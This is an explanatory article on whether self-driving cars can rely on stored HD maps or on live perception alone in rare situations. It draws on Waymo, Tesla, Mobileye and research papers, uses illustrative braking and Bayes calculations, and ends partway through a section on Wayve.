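# Stored maps and live perception in self-driving cars: which can be trusted in rare driving situations

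## What maps store, what live perception does, and which situations are rare

A self-driving car is a road vehicle in which software does some or all of the driving. The software needs information about the road, including where the lanes run, where each one leads and who has to stop. It can get this information from a stored map or from the car's sensors. A high-definition (HD) map is a lane-level map, accurate to centimetres or decimetres, that holds lanes, stop lines, signs, signals and the rules that link them. In live perception, learned models interpret data from cameras, radar or lidar (a scanner that measures distance with laser pulses) while the car drives.

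Every self-driving car uses live perception, since no map contains the other traffic. Companies disagree about whether the car should also carry an HD map. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, says it should, and its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the map as "another input" that works like a memory. But the news site Electrek quoted Andrej Karpathy, Tesla's head of AI in 2020, warning the industry not to count on "HD lidar maps for global deployment". Cars with or without an HD map may also carry an SD (standard-definition) map, an ordinary navigation map of roads and junctions without lane-level geometry.

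### One junction, two cars

Take a car doing 50 km/h, or about 14 metres a second, towards a junction where it has to stop. A tree hides the stop sign until the car is 20 metres from the line. (The numbers are illustrative, but there is nothing exotic about them.)

Suppose first that the car has an HD map. Seven seconds and 100 metres before the stop line, its software already has the positions of the line, the sign and the lane they apply to. It may also have the signs on the other approaches. Waymo (2020), in a post on how it makes its maps, counts this as a separate benefit because the software can react early if a car on the cross street is approaching its stop sign too fast to stop. Braking gently, at 3 metres per second squared, the car needs 32 metres to stop, so it begins to slow about 12 metres before any onboard camera could detect the sign.

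Without the HD map, the car has only the SD map and its cameras to go on at 100 metres. The SD map shows a junction ahead and a turn to make, but usually not who gives way. The cameras show kerbs curving off, a gap between the houses and perhaps a painted stop line, if traffic has not worn it away. A well-trained model might slow the car on those clues alone. If it doesn't, the car is 1.4 seconds from the line when the sign comes into view. If the software then needs half a second of consistent images before it brakes, 13 metres remain, and stopping in that distance takes a deceleration of about 7.4 metres per second squared. That is close to the limit of tyres on a dry road, and the driver behind gets no warning.

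The first car has an advantage only if someone recorded the sign on its map and the sign is still there. If the city had removed the sign last week, the car with the map could brake for a sign that no longer exists.

### What is in an HD map and how people make one

The basic contents of maps for self-driving cars are much the same everywhere. The survey *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving (2025)* lists lane markers, lane edges, pedestrian crossings, road layouts and stop signs; Waymo adds speed limits and the positions of traffic lights. The links between these features are harder to get and probably more valuable. Bieder (2026), in *Learning from Maps*, a doctoral thesis from Karlsruhe, points out that an HD map also records which lane continues into which, and which traffic light governs which lane. A person or a program has to work out these links from the layout of the whole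 junction, because they can't be photographed.

A map can also hold rules and judgements that have no physical marker. In San Francisco, a car may not pass a bus stopped near a "Safety Zone" at more than 10 mph unless otherwise posted, and Waymo encodes those zones in its map. Verger reports in *How Waymo is teaching self-driving cars to deal with the chaos* that the company's maps can include "implied stops", places in car parks where the car should stop even without a sign.

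To make such a map, Waymo's staff drive sensor-equipped cars by hand down every street, turn the lidar data into a three-dimensional picture, add the meaningful features and test the result before the fleet receives it. Zhang, Ravichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Online Mapping for Autonomous Driving*, describe the steps in more detail, for a golf cart on a campus in San Diego:

1. They matched successive lidar scans against each other to build one dense cloud of points covering the route.
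2. They took the path the cart had driven as the centre line of each lane, and had software draw lane boundaries 10 feet to either side, following the California highway manual.
3. They corrected those lines by hand against the point cloud and added crossings and stop signs.
4. They fitted surfaces to the road and gave every point a height.

A person added the stop signs in step 3, so a map made this way would include the hidden sign at the junction with the tree only if the annotator noticed it, perhaps from another angle or because the survey took place in winter. Bieder used a more automatic method. He estimated three-dimensional models of signs, poles and traffic lights with no manual step, but still had people annotate road markings on a reconstructed surface with a resolution of 2 centimetres. He writes that maps made by any method show the road as it was in the past.

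### Localization

To use a stored stop line, a car must first work out where it is relative to that line, a step engineers call localization. Satellite positioning alone isn't accurate or reliable enough. Ordinary receivers can be off by several metres, and a lane is only about three metres wide. Buildings also reflect the signals, and tunnels block them.

So the car combines several sources to estimate its position. It tracks how far it has moved since the last estimate using wheel rotation and an inertial measurement unit, which senses acceleration and rotation. This estimate drifts, so the software corrects it by comparing features the sensors detect, such as poles, building fronts and lane markings, with the same features in the map, and shifting the estimated position until the two line up. Waymo's website gives a similar description of its system, which matches custom maps with real-time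 sensor data.

If the car's estimated position is a metre too far left, every stored lane line will be a metre off too. *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* lists this sensitivity to localization errors as one of the main drawbacks of relying on HD maps. Localization doesn't strictly require an HD map. The network described in *SegLocNet (2025)* can match sensor data against only the roads and buildings in OpenStreetMap, the free public map, but its positions are more accurate where HD data exist.

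### What a learned classifier puts out

Live perception typically turns camera images and lidar points into a list of objects, each with a position and a class such as "pedestrian" or "stop sign". *APIKS (2025)*, which describes an open framework for testing automated driving, uses this arrangement. A classifier assigns the class. It normally gives each decision a score, and the engineers choose a threshold below which the car ignores the result.

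Two errors are possible. A missed detection (a false negative) is a real stop sign that the system fails to report. A false alarm (a false positive) is a report of a stop sign where there is none. The usual measures, which Bieder sets out, are

precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

Suppose a test route has 100 stop signs and the detector reports 95, of which 90 are real. Precision is 90/95, about 95%, and recall is 90%. With a lower threshold, the detector might find 97 of the 100 but report 130 signs, so precision would fall to 75%. No threshold gives both good precision and good recall unless the model itself improves. False alarms are also dangerous, because a car that brakes hard for an imaginary sign may be hit from behind. They are more likely on some streets. In the Fashion District of Los Angeles,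 Waymo found hundreds of mannequins outside the shops, which a classifier could mistake for pedestrians about to cross.

The stop sign behind the tree is a real case from Tesla's development work. *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign*, a short article on a talk Karpathy gave in 2020, reports that his engineers could tell the system was detecting signs behind foliage poorly because, among other things, the boxes it drew around them flickered. They trained a rough detector for half-hidden signs, used it on customers' cars to collect tens of thousands of similar images, and retrained the system on those. The account is old and gives no error rate before or after. It does illustrate the usual remedy among developers who rely on live perception, which is to collect many similar examples and retrain rather than record the one sign in a map.

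### Online mapping

Online mapping means inferring lanes, road edges and crossings from sensor data during the drive instead of loading them from storage. Lanes are long, often half worn away, and defined partly by what they connect to. In the system that Zhang and colleagues put on their golf cart, one network labels every pixel of two forward camera images with a class, such as road or marking. The software then projects the lidar points onto the labelled images to give each point a class, and assembles the points into a semantic map of the surroundings. A second network converts that map into a set of lines covering an area of 30 by 60 metres. Each line has a class (boundary, divider or crossing) and exactly 20 points with coordinates.

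Earlier systems labelled each cell of an overhead view, and their output needed error-prone clean-up before a planner could use it. *From Static to Dynamic*, a survey by Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), traces the move from these systems to models such as MapTR, which predict all the points of every line at once. The survey also lists blind spots, vehicles in the way and bad weather as remaining problems. Some researchers therefore give the model an SD map as well, because its basic road layout helps the model estimate where hidden lanes run.

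Range also limits live perception. Bieder notes that much of the earlier work used a standard range of 30 metres along the road and 15 metres to the side. A car at 50 km/h covers 30 metres in just over two seconds, and the gentle stop at the junction took 32 metres. More recent models reach considerably further, particularly when they can use an existing map or recordings from earlier drives.

Driving without an HD map is called mapless driving. The term is slightly misleading, because such systems may still use an SD map to find their route. Bieder prefers "less-map" for systems that do.

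### What counts as rare

The obvious way to measure rarity is by distance driven. To build *WOD-E2E*, a public dataset of difficult scenes, Xu, Lin and colleagues at Waymo (2025) automatically filtered 6,391,012 miles of recent driving logs for unusual situations. The filter kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1%. Human reviewers accepted roughly 30% of those, which leaves 0.03% of the total, or about one mile in 3,000. At that rate, a person who drives 10,000 miles a year would encounter about three such miles annually. Waymo says its cars drive millions of miles a week, and they would encounter about 300 such miles in every million.

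That 0.03% combines scenes that Xu and colleagues sort into 11 categories, including construction, cut-ins by other cars, special vehicles, and debris that includes animals and furniture. These scenes are part of the long tail, the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together make up a real share of driving. However, the percentage depends on what the filter was looking for, and the categories mostly describe events. The filter would probably miss a junction with a bizarre layout and no traffic, so we can't use the figure to determine how much of the long tail a map could help with.

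It is useful to measure how rare a situation is at a particular place as well as across the whole road network. Let *p* be the share of all driving in which the situation occurs, and let *p(x)* be the share of passes through place *x* in which it occurs. All rare situations have a small *p*, but they differ in *p(x)*.

With place-bound rarity, *p* is tiny, but *p(x)* is at or near 1 in some places. A five-way junction with a tram line through the middle is very rare across the network, but the people who live beside it see it every day. With transient rarity, *p(x)* is small everywhere. A police officer directing traffic could turn up at any junction, but is almost never at a particular one. A survey car that drives past once or twice will record nearly all place-bound rarities and almost no transient ones.

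Two other kinds of rare situation don't come from the road itself. Rare sensing conditions, such as low sun, snow or a blocked lens, can spoil the data even when the road hasn't changed. Other road users can also do rare things on an ordinary street in perfect light. Real cases often mix these kinds. For example, the sign behind the tree is tied to a particular place, but it is a problem only because the leaves hide it.

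| Situation | Kind of rarity | Could an HD map hold it? | What is left to live perception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd junction | Place-bound | Yes: lanes, connections, priority | Other traffic; any change since the survey |
| Level crossing | Place-bound | Yes: the crossing and its stop line | The train, the lights, the barrier |
| Stop sign behind a tree | Place-bound, with a poor view | Yes, if the survey caught it | Confirming that the sign is still there |
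| Lane lines under snow | Sensing condition | Yes: the lines | Enough landmarks for localization; grip |
| Road works | Transient | Partly: only after a car or a person reports them | Cones, workers, temporary lanes |
| Dark traffic signals | Transient | Partly: where the signals hang, not that they are out | Noticing that no lamp is lit |
| Wrong-way driver | Behaviour | Partly: the legal direction of the lane | The oncoming car |
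| Stopped school bus | Transient | No | The bus, its lights and stop arm, children |
| Flooded road | Transient | No, beyond marking a dip that often floods | The water and its depth |
| Hand signals from police | Transient | No | Who is signalling, to whom, and what it means |
| Fallen load | Transient | No | The object, and whether to brake or steer round it |

Whether live perception can replace the map is an open question only for the top four rows, where the map stores the answer and a car without one has to work it out from its sensors in time. The map doesn't store the answer for the bottom four, so even a car with an excellent map has to recognise the officer's raised hand through live perception. Waymo does not claim otherwise. It sends such scenes to a vision-language model (a model trained on images and text together), which gives hints to the faster system that drives. Waymo does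 claim that a stored map helps indirectly by freeing computing power for whatever is new, such as a sudden detour or a temporary stop sign. This is plausible, but Waymo offers no measurements.

In two of the three "partly" rows, the map helps the car recognize the rare situation. Waymo has published a video of one of its cars in San Francisco meeting a driver going the wrong way down a one-way street. The sensors detected the vehicle, and the map recorded that the street was one-way. A map also helps with dark signals, because an unlit traffic light is nearly invisible at night and a car with no record of it may treat the junction as open road. With road works, the map can mislead the car, since the stored lanes may now be wrong. Waymo says its cars detect such changes by comparing sensor data with the map and share them with the rest of the fleet, but the first car to arrive has no such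 update.

### Who is watching

How much any of these misses matters depends on whether a person is there to catch it. The engineering society SAE International grades automation from 0 to 5. At Level 1 the system helps with either steering or speed, and at Level 2 with both. At both levels a human driver supervises throughout and is responsible. At Level 3 the system drives itself in some conditions, and the human must take over on request. At Level 4 the car is driverless within a defined area and set of conditions, and no human is responsible for supervising it there. Level 5 would remove the limits on area and conditions.

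At the same junction, a Level 2 car without a map runs the stop sign only if both the system and the person behind the wheel miss it. If the person catches 99 of every 100 system misses, removing that person without changing the software makes the car run a hundred times as many stop signs. Real supervisors are probably less reliable than that after a few thousand uneventful miles, so the increase would be smaller, but there would still be one. Other safeguards remain, such as Waymo's separate onboard check, which compares every planned path with physical limits and traffic law. But such a check can enforce a stop only if the map includes the stop sign or the sensors detect it.

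Supervision also hides errors from the developer. Waymo argues that a human in the car may unconsciously smooth over novel situations, so nobody learns what the system would have done. It calls the plan of improving driver assistance until it becomes full autonomy a "false summit". Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* (2026) reads this as aimed at Tesla, which is following that plan with its Full Self-Driving software. Waymo competes with Tesla and has an obvious interest in making this argument, but the problem is real. If a driver brakes early out of habit at a junction with a tree in front of the sign, there is no record that the software was about to miss the sign.

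The levels also affect how practical a map is. A Level 4 service runs in a defined area, so its operator can survey every street there before carrying passengers. A Level 2 system that a carmaker sells to the public has to work wherever the owner drives.

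## The case for keeping a stored map

Companies that drive with HD maps claim that a car with both a map and live perception is safer than a car with live perception alone. Waymo restated this position in August 2026, in its list of ten lessons from more than 200 million driverless miles. It says it treats the map much like a sensor, as an additional source of information, and finds it especially useful in poor visibility and on complicated roads. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, argued in an interview for Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that better AI can't fully make up for inadequate sensing or for the lack of an HD map. Axios points out that the safety standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt also favour Waymo, because it has the biggest head start.

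Other companies hold much the same view. Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance and self-driving technology, calls its map "another sensor". In a job notice, *Software Engineer* (2026), Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox describes HD maps as "foundational" to safe driving at scale. In a second notice, Zoox writes that without precise calibration, localization and mapping, its vehicles would be "at a disadvantage" in perceiving the world. Job notices are weak technical evidence, but they show that Zoox was still hiring people to build maps in 2026. The Dutch mapmaker TomTom, which has a commercial interest in maps, published *There's no such thing as mapless automated driving* (Bansal, 2026), which describes a map as a "shared memory" of what many vehicles have met on a road.

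A stored map can be thought of as a sensor that has no maximum range and that nothing on the road can block, but its readings may be months old. Supporters think the benefits outweigh this drawback. A map shows the car what its other sensors can't yet detect, records which signal governs which lane, and gives the car the layout of an unusual junction in advance. Engineers can also check all this information before the first driverless trip.

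### Seeing past the tree

In February 2023 snow fell on Las Vegas and covered lane markings and even stop signs. Sharma (2023), in *Technically Speaking*, an engineering series from the robotaxi developer Motional, writes that the company's cars can still drive in a light coating like this because each one carries a map of every traffic light, stop line and bicycle lane in its district. He makes the same point with a photograph of the Las Vegas Strip, where traffic has almost completely worn away the lane lines. Mobileye also sells this ability, listing "occluded traffic sign support" in its *Product Portfolio 2024* (2024) among the functions that its cloud-enhanced driver assistance adds to the basic version.

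According to Mobileye's *HD Maps vs AV Maps* (2021), a self-driving car needs to know about the area within roughly 200 metres of it. At 50 km/h, the car takes more than 14 seconds to cover that distance, compared with about two seconds for a 30-metre range.

A car without an HD map could slow down whenever its view is poor, as a careful driver does. Waymo's own cars do this, and Waymo says they don't "outdrive" what they can see, for example on a blind curve. But a car without an HD map would have to creep past every tree that might hide a sign, which would be slow and annoy the drivers behind it. To slow down only where it matters, the car needs some reason to suspect that a sign is there.

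### What a missed detection means

Bayes' rule, the standard way to combine an earlier expectation with new evidence, shows how much weight that suspicion deserves. Suppose the car in the previous section's example is now close enough to the junction to see the stop sign if it is there. All the numbers here are illustrative. The detector finds 98% of stop signs and misses 2%. On approaches with no stop sign, it raises a false alarm 0.1% of the time and correctly reports nothing the other 99.9%. On this approach it reports nothing. How likely is it that there is a sign anyway?

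P(sign | no report) = P(no report | sign) × P(sign) / [P(no report | sign) × P(sign) + P(no report | no sign) × P(no sign)]

It is easier to follow with counts. Suppose first that the HD map shows a sign, and that such map entries are right 99.9% of the time. Out of 100,000 approaches like this:

1. 99,900 have a sign, and the detector misses 2% of them, or 1,998.
2. 100 have no sign, because the map is wrong, and the detector correctly reports nothing on almost all of those 100.
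3. So the detector reports nothing on about 2,098 approaches, and 1,998 of them do have a sign. That is about 95%.

Now suppose the car has no map and knows only that one approach in 100 has a stop sign. Out of 100,000 approaches, 1,000 have a sign, and the detector misses 20 of them. The other 99,000 have no sign, and the detector reports nothing on 98,901 of them. So when the detector reports nothing, a sign is present in 20 of 98,921 cases, or about 0.02%.

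Both cars have the same detector, which makes the same mistake in each, but the car with a stored map should still stop, while the car without one has almost no reason to.

The 1% base rate slightly understates the information available to a car without an HD map, which can also use clues from the SD map, kerbs and road markings. The table adds a case in which these clues raise the chance of a sign to 30%, and another in which the HD map shows no sign.

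| What the car has to go on | Chance of a sign beforehand | If the detector reports nothing | If the detector reports a sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| HD map shows a sign | 99.9% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| Clues suggest a minor road | 30% | 0.9% | 99.8% |
| Base rate only | 1% | 0.02% | 91% |
| HD map shows no sign | 0.1% | 0.002% | 50% |

Even with better clues, the car must start out about 98% sure that there is a stop sign to have even a 50% chance of one after the detector finds none. The same applies to the map. If only 98% of its stop-sign entries were right, the chance of a sign would also drop to about 50% when the detector found none, so the argument works only for a company that keeps its map much more reliable than its detector.

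The calculation also assumes that the detector had a fair chance of finding the sign. At 100 metres it had none, because the tree blocked its view. A blocked detector reports nothing whether or not there is a sign, so its output is not evidence either way, and the probability of a sign stays where it was beforehand, at 99.9% with the map and 1% without. The mapped car can therefore start braking before its cameras have detected anything.

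The last row of the table concerns false alarms. Waymo gives two real sources of them, a stop sign reflected in a shop window and a picture of one on the back of a bus, and says lidar can help reveal that the "sign" is just a reflection or an image. A map helps by lowering the car's confidence in any sign the map doesn't show, in this case from 91% to 50%. But it would also lower the car's confidence in a real stop sign that a road crew had put up that morning.

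### Which light is for which lane

Engineers worked out how to use a map in this way for traffic lights around 2011. The 2007 Urban Challenge, a race for self-driving cars run by the American defence research agency DARPA, had taken place on a closed course with no traffic lights. Stanford's entry, a Volkswagen called Junior, completed it without a prerecorded laser map, according to *Automatic laser calibration, mapping, and localization for autonomous vehicles* (Levinson, 2011). When the Stanford group moved to real streets, it had to deal with traffic lights.

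Traffic lights are awkward because lidar and radar can't tell red from green. Only a camera can, and a city at night is full of red and green things. Fairfield and Urmson (2011), in *Traffic Light Mapping and Detection*, a paper from Google, where Waymo began, used a stored map to predict where each light would be. They mapped more than four thousand lights and tested the detector on thousands of drives through intersections. Levinson, Askeland and colleagues (2011), in *Towards Fully Autonomous Driving*, describe the Stanford version step by step:

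1. The software loads a list of the positions of all the traffic lights.
2. It starts to look for a light at a distance that depends on the camera's resolution and the car's braking distance.
3. Using the car's own position, it calculates where the light should appear in the camera image and marks out a region around that point.
4. It compares that region with a template of a traffic light, and combines the result with those from earlier images, allowing for some error in position.
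5. It picks the most likely spot and reads the colour there.

So the map determines where the classifier looks. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a detector mistakes one image patch in a million for a light, and that each camera image contains a million patches. It will report about one false light per image. If the map narrows the search to 1% of the image, that falls to about one false light per hundred images. The engineers can then lower the detector's threshold to catch more dim or half-hidden lights without causing many false alarms.

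The map also records what each light controls. In one example from Levinson and colleagues, the software tracks three lights at a junction and ignores the left-turn signals because they don't apply to the car's lane. Where several lights govern the same lane, it combines them as separate measurements, so it matters less if a truck hides one. With these methods, Junior drove through junctions with traffic lights in real traffic for the first time, though always with a safety driver.

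The idea spread to Oxford, where Barnes (2015) also projected the stored positions of traffic lights into the camera image, and used the uncertainty in each position to decide how much of the image to search. Urmson went on to co-found Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, and Levinson co-founded Zoox. Motional uses the same method to pick out signals among the coloured lights of Las Vegas. But Sharma also warns that the car could miss a traffic light that isn't on the map, as one would expect if the software has come to depend on the map to find them.

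Mobileye thinks the most valuable part of a map is the links between traffic lights and the lanes they control, and says conventional HD maps lack these links unless somebody enters them by hand. This sales argument is too sweeping, since Google's map already held the links in 2011. But Mobileye is right that precise positions aren't enough, because a car that knows the location of every light to the centimetre can still obey the wrong one.

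Researchers are trying to build learned models that work out during the drive which lights and signs apply to which lanes. Pham, Witte and colleagues, in *Coherent Online Road Topology Estimation and Reasoning with Standard-Definition Maps*, present a network that detects lanes, lights and signs in camera images, then gives every pairing of a lane with a light or sign a score between 0 and 1 for how likely they are to belong together. The network has to do this in the seconds before the junction, from one approach and with traffic in the way, whereas a person making a map can study the junction from every side for hours.

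### One example is enough

A stored map has its clearest advantage in situations that are rare because the place itself is unusual. An odd junction, for example, is the same every time the car reaches it. Waymo compares its cars to a driver who has used the same road hundreds of times and can concentrate on whatever has changed.

Some of its examples are mundane. Many shops have roller shutters and dropped kerbs that look almost like driveways. If the map marks the actual driveways, the car can use it to identify where another vehicle might pull out. The Golden Gate Bridge has lanes that change direction with the traffic flow. A map can mark those lanes as reversible, but the car still has to determine their current direction.

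Developers can also store advice about how to drive on particular roads. Axios' *Self-driving cars would be nowhere without HD maps* (2021) reports that they can tell a car to stay below the speed limit on a certain stretch, or to stop beyond the line at a junction where the view from the line is bad. Mobileye's map also records the usual speed of traffic, regardless of the posted limit. A car's camera can't get any of this information from the street, at least not on a first visit.

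Companies without maps would argue that their models can learn unusual features too, and sometimes they are right. When Google's team chose Austin as a test city, it noticed that most of the traffic lights there were horizontal, while those at home in Mountain View were typically vertical. Austin's lights were also dimmer. Waymo's *Getting the green light in Austin* (2016) explains that the team first drove the city by hand and recorded details such as the height of the signals. It also collected pictures of the lights and added them to a database of millions of others. A developer without HD maps could have collected the same pictures as training data.

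A learned model needs many similar examples, like the ones Tesla collected of half-hidden stop signs. Austin's many horizontal traffic lights could provide them, but there may be only one five-way junction with a tram line through the middle. A model might still handle that junction by generalising from others, and whether models do that well enough is probably the most important disagreement between the two sides. A stored map doesn't need to generalise, because once somebody has recorded the junction correctly, every car in the fleet has that record until the road changes.

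A stored map helps only on roads that somebody has mapped, so people often object that maps can't scale. Mobileye addresses this by collecting map data from its customers' cars. Mobileye (2026) says its crowdsourced data cover more than 95% of public roads in the United States and Europe, and that over 8 million vehicles supplied data from 34 billion miles of driving last year. These figures make it hard to argue that detailed maps must stay confined to a few cities, but they don't measure how accurate or recent the information is on quiet roads that few of those vehicles use.

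### Checking before the first trip

Waymo says HD maps "jump-start" its validation process, so it can carry riders without a human driver from the first trip. It doesn't explain how, but there is a sensible argument for this claim.

A stored map is a finite list of facts that exists before the car sets off, so people can check it line by line. The output of live perception exists only while the car is driving and varies with the light, weather and traffic, so engineers can only estimate how often it will be wrong. A map is also easier to correct. A reviewer can move a misplaced stop line without changing anything elsewhere. Retraining a network to fix its errors at one junction may change what it does at others, so engineers have to test for that.

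At Stanford, Levinson and colleagues built a laser-based detector to reduce the labour of adding signs to maps. Its precision was 89%, meaning that about one in nine of the signs it reported was false. That is too many errors for a car to act on while driving, but the detector was still very useful for making a map, because a person could delete the false signs before any car relied on them. Motional still uses human annotators to correct its software's mistakes, such as a lane divider that doesn't line up with the real one.

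Suppose a city has 5,000 approaches with stop signs, and each reviewer overlooks a missing or wrong map entry one time in 100. If two reviewers make unrelated mistakes, they will both overlook the same error only one time in 10,000. Even if all 5,000 entries started out wrong, we would expect fewer than one error to remain. In practice reviewers' mistakes are related, since both may be looking at the same recording, where a tree hides the sign. More errors would therefore remain than this calculation suggests, but the second reviewer would still catch most of the errors the first one missed.

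However, the reviewers have checked only that the map matches the survey, not whether the street has changed since then or whether the car will behave sensibly there.

### How much the map helps

These arguments are stronger than the numbers the companies offer for them. Waymo's August statement, Sharma's account of Motional and Mobileye's description of its map all lack a figure for how many more signs or lights the cars detect with the map than without it. Thirumalai told Axios that, when training its models, Waymo found visibility far better with cameras, lidar and radar together than with one or more of them removed. The same kind of comparison would be useful for the map, but the interview reports none.

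Recent research doesn't directly test whether stored maps make cars drive better. Pham and colleagues report that their network beats earlier methods by a large margin on OpenLane-V2, a public dataset for detecting lanes and their connections. The network uses stored data, but from a standard-definition (SD) map. They also made several other changes, including adding a memory of earlier images and extra training on turns, so we can't tell how much of the margin came from the map. Motional's most precise figure is that one machine-learning tool cut the time annotators spend adding lanes and similar details by 21%. This makes maps cheaper, which matters, but it isn't evidence that they improve driving.

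Older work at least shows that localization error need not cancel the benefit of a stored map. Bârsan (2021), in *Scaling up Precise Localization for Autonomous Robots*, a talk on research at Toronto and Uber, reported that errors below 20 centimetres in the car's estimated position had little effect on perception and planning. Larger errors did more damage to planning. Junior's estimated position was already accurate to within 10 centimetres from side to side in 2011, and Mobileye claims 10-centimetre accuracy for its own map. Bârsan also says that HD maps improve motion forecasting, the prediction of where other road users will go. This is plausible, because a driver in a left-turn lane will usually turn left, but the talk includes no figure for the gain.

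A convincing test would train two versions of the same system, one with the map and one without, and compare them on the same roads. Switching the map off in a system that has learned to rely on it would instead make live perception look worse than it is. The test would count missed signs and wrong lanes separately at ordinary and unusual junctions. If the case for maps is right, most of the gain from the map should appear at the unusual junctions. Waymo has more driverless experience than almost anyone and is well placed to run such a test and publish the results.

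### What this side concedes

HD maps take a lot of work to build and keep current. Sharma admits that mapping a mid-sized American city can take months, and that this will hold back companies that want to expand quickly. Motional hopes machine learning will cut the time to days. Bârsan lists expensive upkeep and outdated information among the limitations of HD maps. Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive, was blunter about companies that survey a limited area in great detail. He said that safety-critical maps need updating in near-real time and added, "How to do that, I don't know," according to Mobility Engineering's *Mobileye on the Road*. Mobileye has a commercial reason to say so, since it sells the crowdsourced alternative, but Waymo also puts a lot of effort into having its own cars report changes.

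Supporters of stored maps don't claim that maps cover transient events. Waymo, for example, relies on live perception for unmapped road closures and construction zones. Stored maps have had this limit from the start. In 2011 the self-driving car Junior could find its position on a map to within centimetres, but Levinson and colleagues wrote that no autonomous vehicle had handled construction zones or accident scenes nearly as well as a human driver. A company that keeps a map must therefore pay for it and still build most of the live perception that its mapless competitors need.

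## The case for driving from live perception alone

Faced with the same double expense, Tesla and Wayve concluded that they should stop paying for the map. Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, which perceives the road mainly through cameras, is the best-known product of this kind. Wayve, a British company that sells driving software to carmakers, also rejects HD maps, but it will use radar and lidar where a carmaker fits them. Karpathy tended to attack lidar and HD maps together, but Wayve's choice shows that a company can use lidar without an HD map.

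### Every junction for the first time

Karpathy explained Tesla's position at academic workshops in 2020 and 2021, while he led the company's AI work. In 2020 he showed videos of a Tesla and a Waymo car each making a turn, and pointed out that they looked identical. He said Waymo's car was "on rails" because its path through the turn and the relevant traffic lights had been identified in advance. Electrek's *Tesla admits its approach to self-driving is harder but might be* (2020) quotes him as saying of Tesla's cars, "every single intersection we come up to, we see it for the first time."

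A year later, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla's Andrej Karpathy Gives A Keynote At CVPO 2021 Workshop*, Karpathy listed what the car has to work out on arrival, including where the lanes and traffic lights are, how the lanes connect, and which light controls which lane. Supporters of maps consider these links the most valuable information in a map, and Karpathy agreed that working them out live is much harder than loading them from a map.

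He accepted the difficulty because he thought HD maps could never cover the roads Tesla's customers use. In 2020 he said it was extremely difficult to do change detection, which means detecting when a road no longer matches its map. TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don't need lidar* (2021) reports that he called collecting, building and maintaining such maps "unscalable" in 2021. But a working vision system can go out to millions of cars as a software update and in principle drive anywhere.

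Map Happenings (2022), a blog by a veteran of MapQuest and Apple Maps, puts the US road network at four million drivable miles and reports that even its speed limits were horribly hard to keep up to date. At 200 miles per car per day, covering the network daily would take 20,000 cars with no overlap between their routes. No company is likely to run a survey fleet that size. But millions of customers' cars already carry cameras, so the objection is much stronger against companies that survey roads with their own vehicles than against Mobileye.

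Fortune (2015) reported that Tesla was making high-precision maps for its Autopilot system. By April 2019 Elon Musk, its chief executive, was calling high-precision lane lines "a huge mistake" that Tesla had reversed. According to 9to5Google's *Elon Musk criticizes LIDAR & HD mapping from Waymo, self-driving competitors*, he said dependence on such maps makes a system "extremely brittle", meaning that the car can't adapt when the road changes. He didn't say what had gone wrong in Tesla's own trial, which would have been more useful evidence.

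At the same event Musk said that a car that needs a geofence (a boundary it can't drive beyond) isn't really self-driving. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autonomy Day Video & Dozens Of Quotes* (2019) also records his forecast that Tesla would have robotaxis with nobody in them in 2020. That forecast was years too early. In June 2026 Tesla was running such a service in three Texas cities, so for now it is also introducing driverless cars city by city.

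### One network from camera to steering wheel

Ashok Elluswamy, who now leads Tesla's AI team, made a broader case in an October 2025 talk, *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*. Tesla used to split the work into modules, with one part detecting objects and another planning a path. He described a single network that takes in video and other data and outputs the next steering and acceleration commands, which engineers call end-to-end driving. The network no longer has to produce a list of vehicles and road edges first, though engineers can have it produce one when they want to find out why it did something.

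He gave a rough calculation of how much data the network has to digest, which Wallstreetcn's *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD* (2025) reprints in translation. Take seven cameras with 5 million pixels each, running at 36 frames a second, keep 30 seconds of history, and cut every image into patches of 5 by 5 pixels:

7 × 36 × 30 × 5,000,000 / 25 ≈ 1.5 billion patches

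Elluswamy rounds the total, including the other inputs, to about 2 billion units, which the network has to reduce to two, the steering and the acceleration. With that many inputs, some will coincide with braking by chance, and a network could learn to brake in response to shaking tree branches. His remedy is a very large and varied supply of examples.

Elluswamy argues for end-to-end driving mostly from judgements that are hard to write as rules. One of his videos shows a Tesla crossing into an empty oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. In another, a car waits for a straggling chicken to finish crossing the road, and in a third, a car backs up and steers round some geese that have settled on it. A module that output only "birds on road" would omit whether the birds were crossing or had settled, which is why one car waits and the other goes round.

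These are good reasons to let a network learn how to drive, but they don't bear on whether it should have an HD map. *AutoE2E* (2026) describes an end-to-end system for the open-source Autoware project that still requires one. Its developers hope to switch to a navigation map later, because that kind is available at scale. Some groups drop the HD map without going end-to-end from the camera. At the carmaker Jidu Auto, Sun, Jia and colleagues (2024) trained one network for prediction, decisions and planning, described in *GAD-Generative Learning for HD Map-Free Autonomous Driving*, because they thought hand-written planning rules could never cover every unusual case. They used only 10 hours of human driving and ran the network on a car with its factory sensors. Ten hours can't include many rare situations, so the work shows that the approach runs on a production car but provides little evidence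 of how it handles those situations.

The better evidence for dropping the map is how well the software drives in a country that is new to it. In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (June 2026), Elluswamy said that the first version Tesla shipped in China had "literally zero China data" behind it. He showed one of these cars meeting another on a narrow mountain road and reversing a long way until there was room to pass. No HD map would have included that maneuver. But he chose the clips, and he gave no failure rate for China. The car presumably also had a navigation map of China, since it needs one to find its route.

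Alex Kendall, Wayve's chief executive, is more informative because he says where his system struggles. In *Reimagining an autonomous vehicle* (2021), Wayve argued that self-driving cars had not scaled easily and that the industry needed to rethink them around machine learning, an approach Wayve calls AV2.0. In an interview for Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Kendall said Wayve had driven in more than 500 cities within a year. Journalists rode in a Nissan running Wayve's software in Tokyo four months after the company first drove there.

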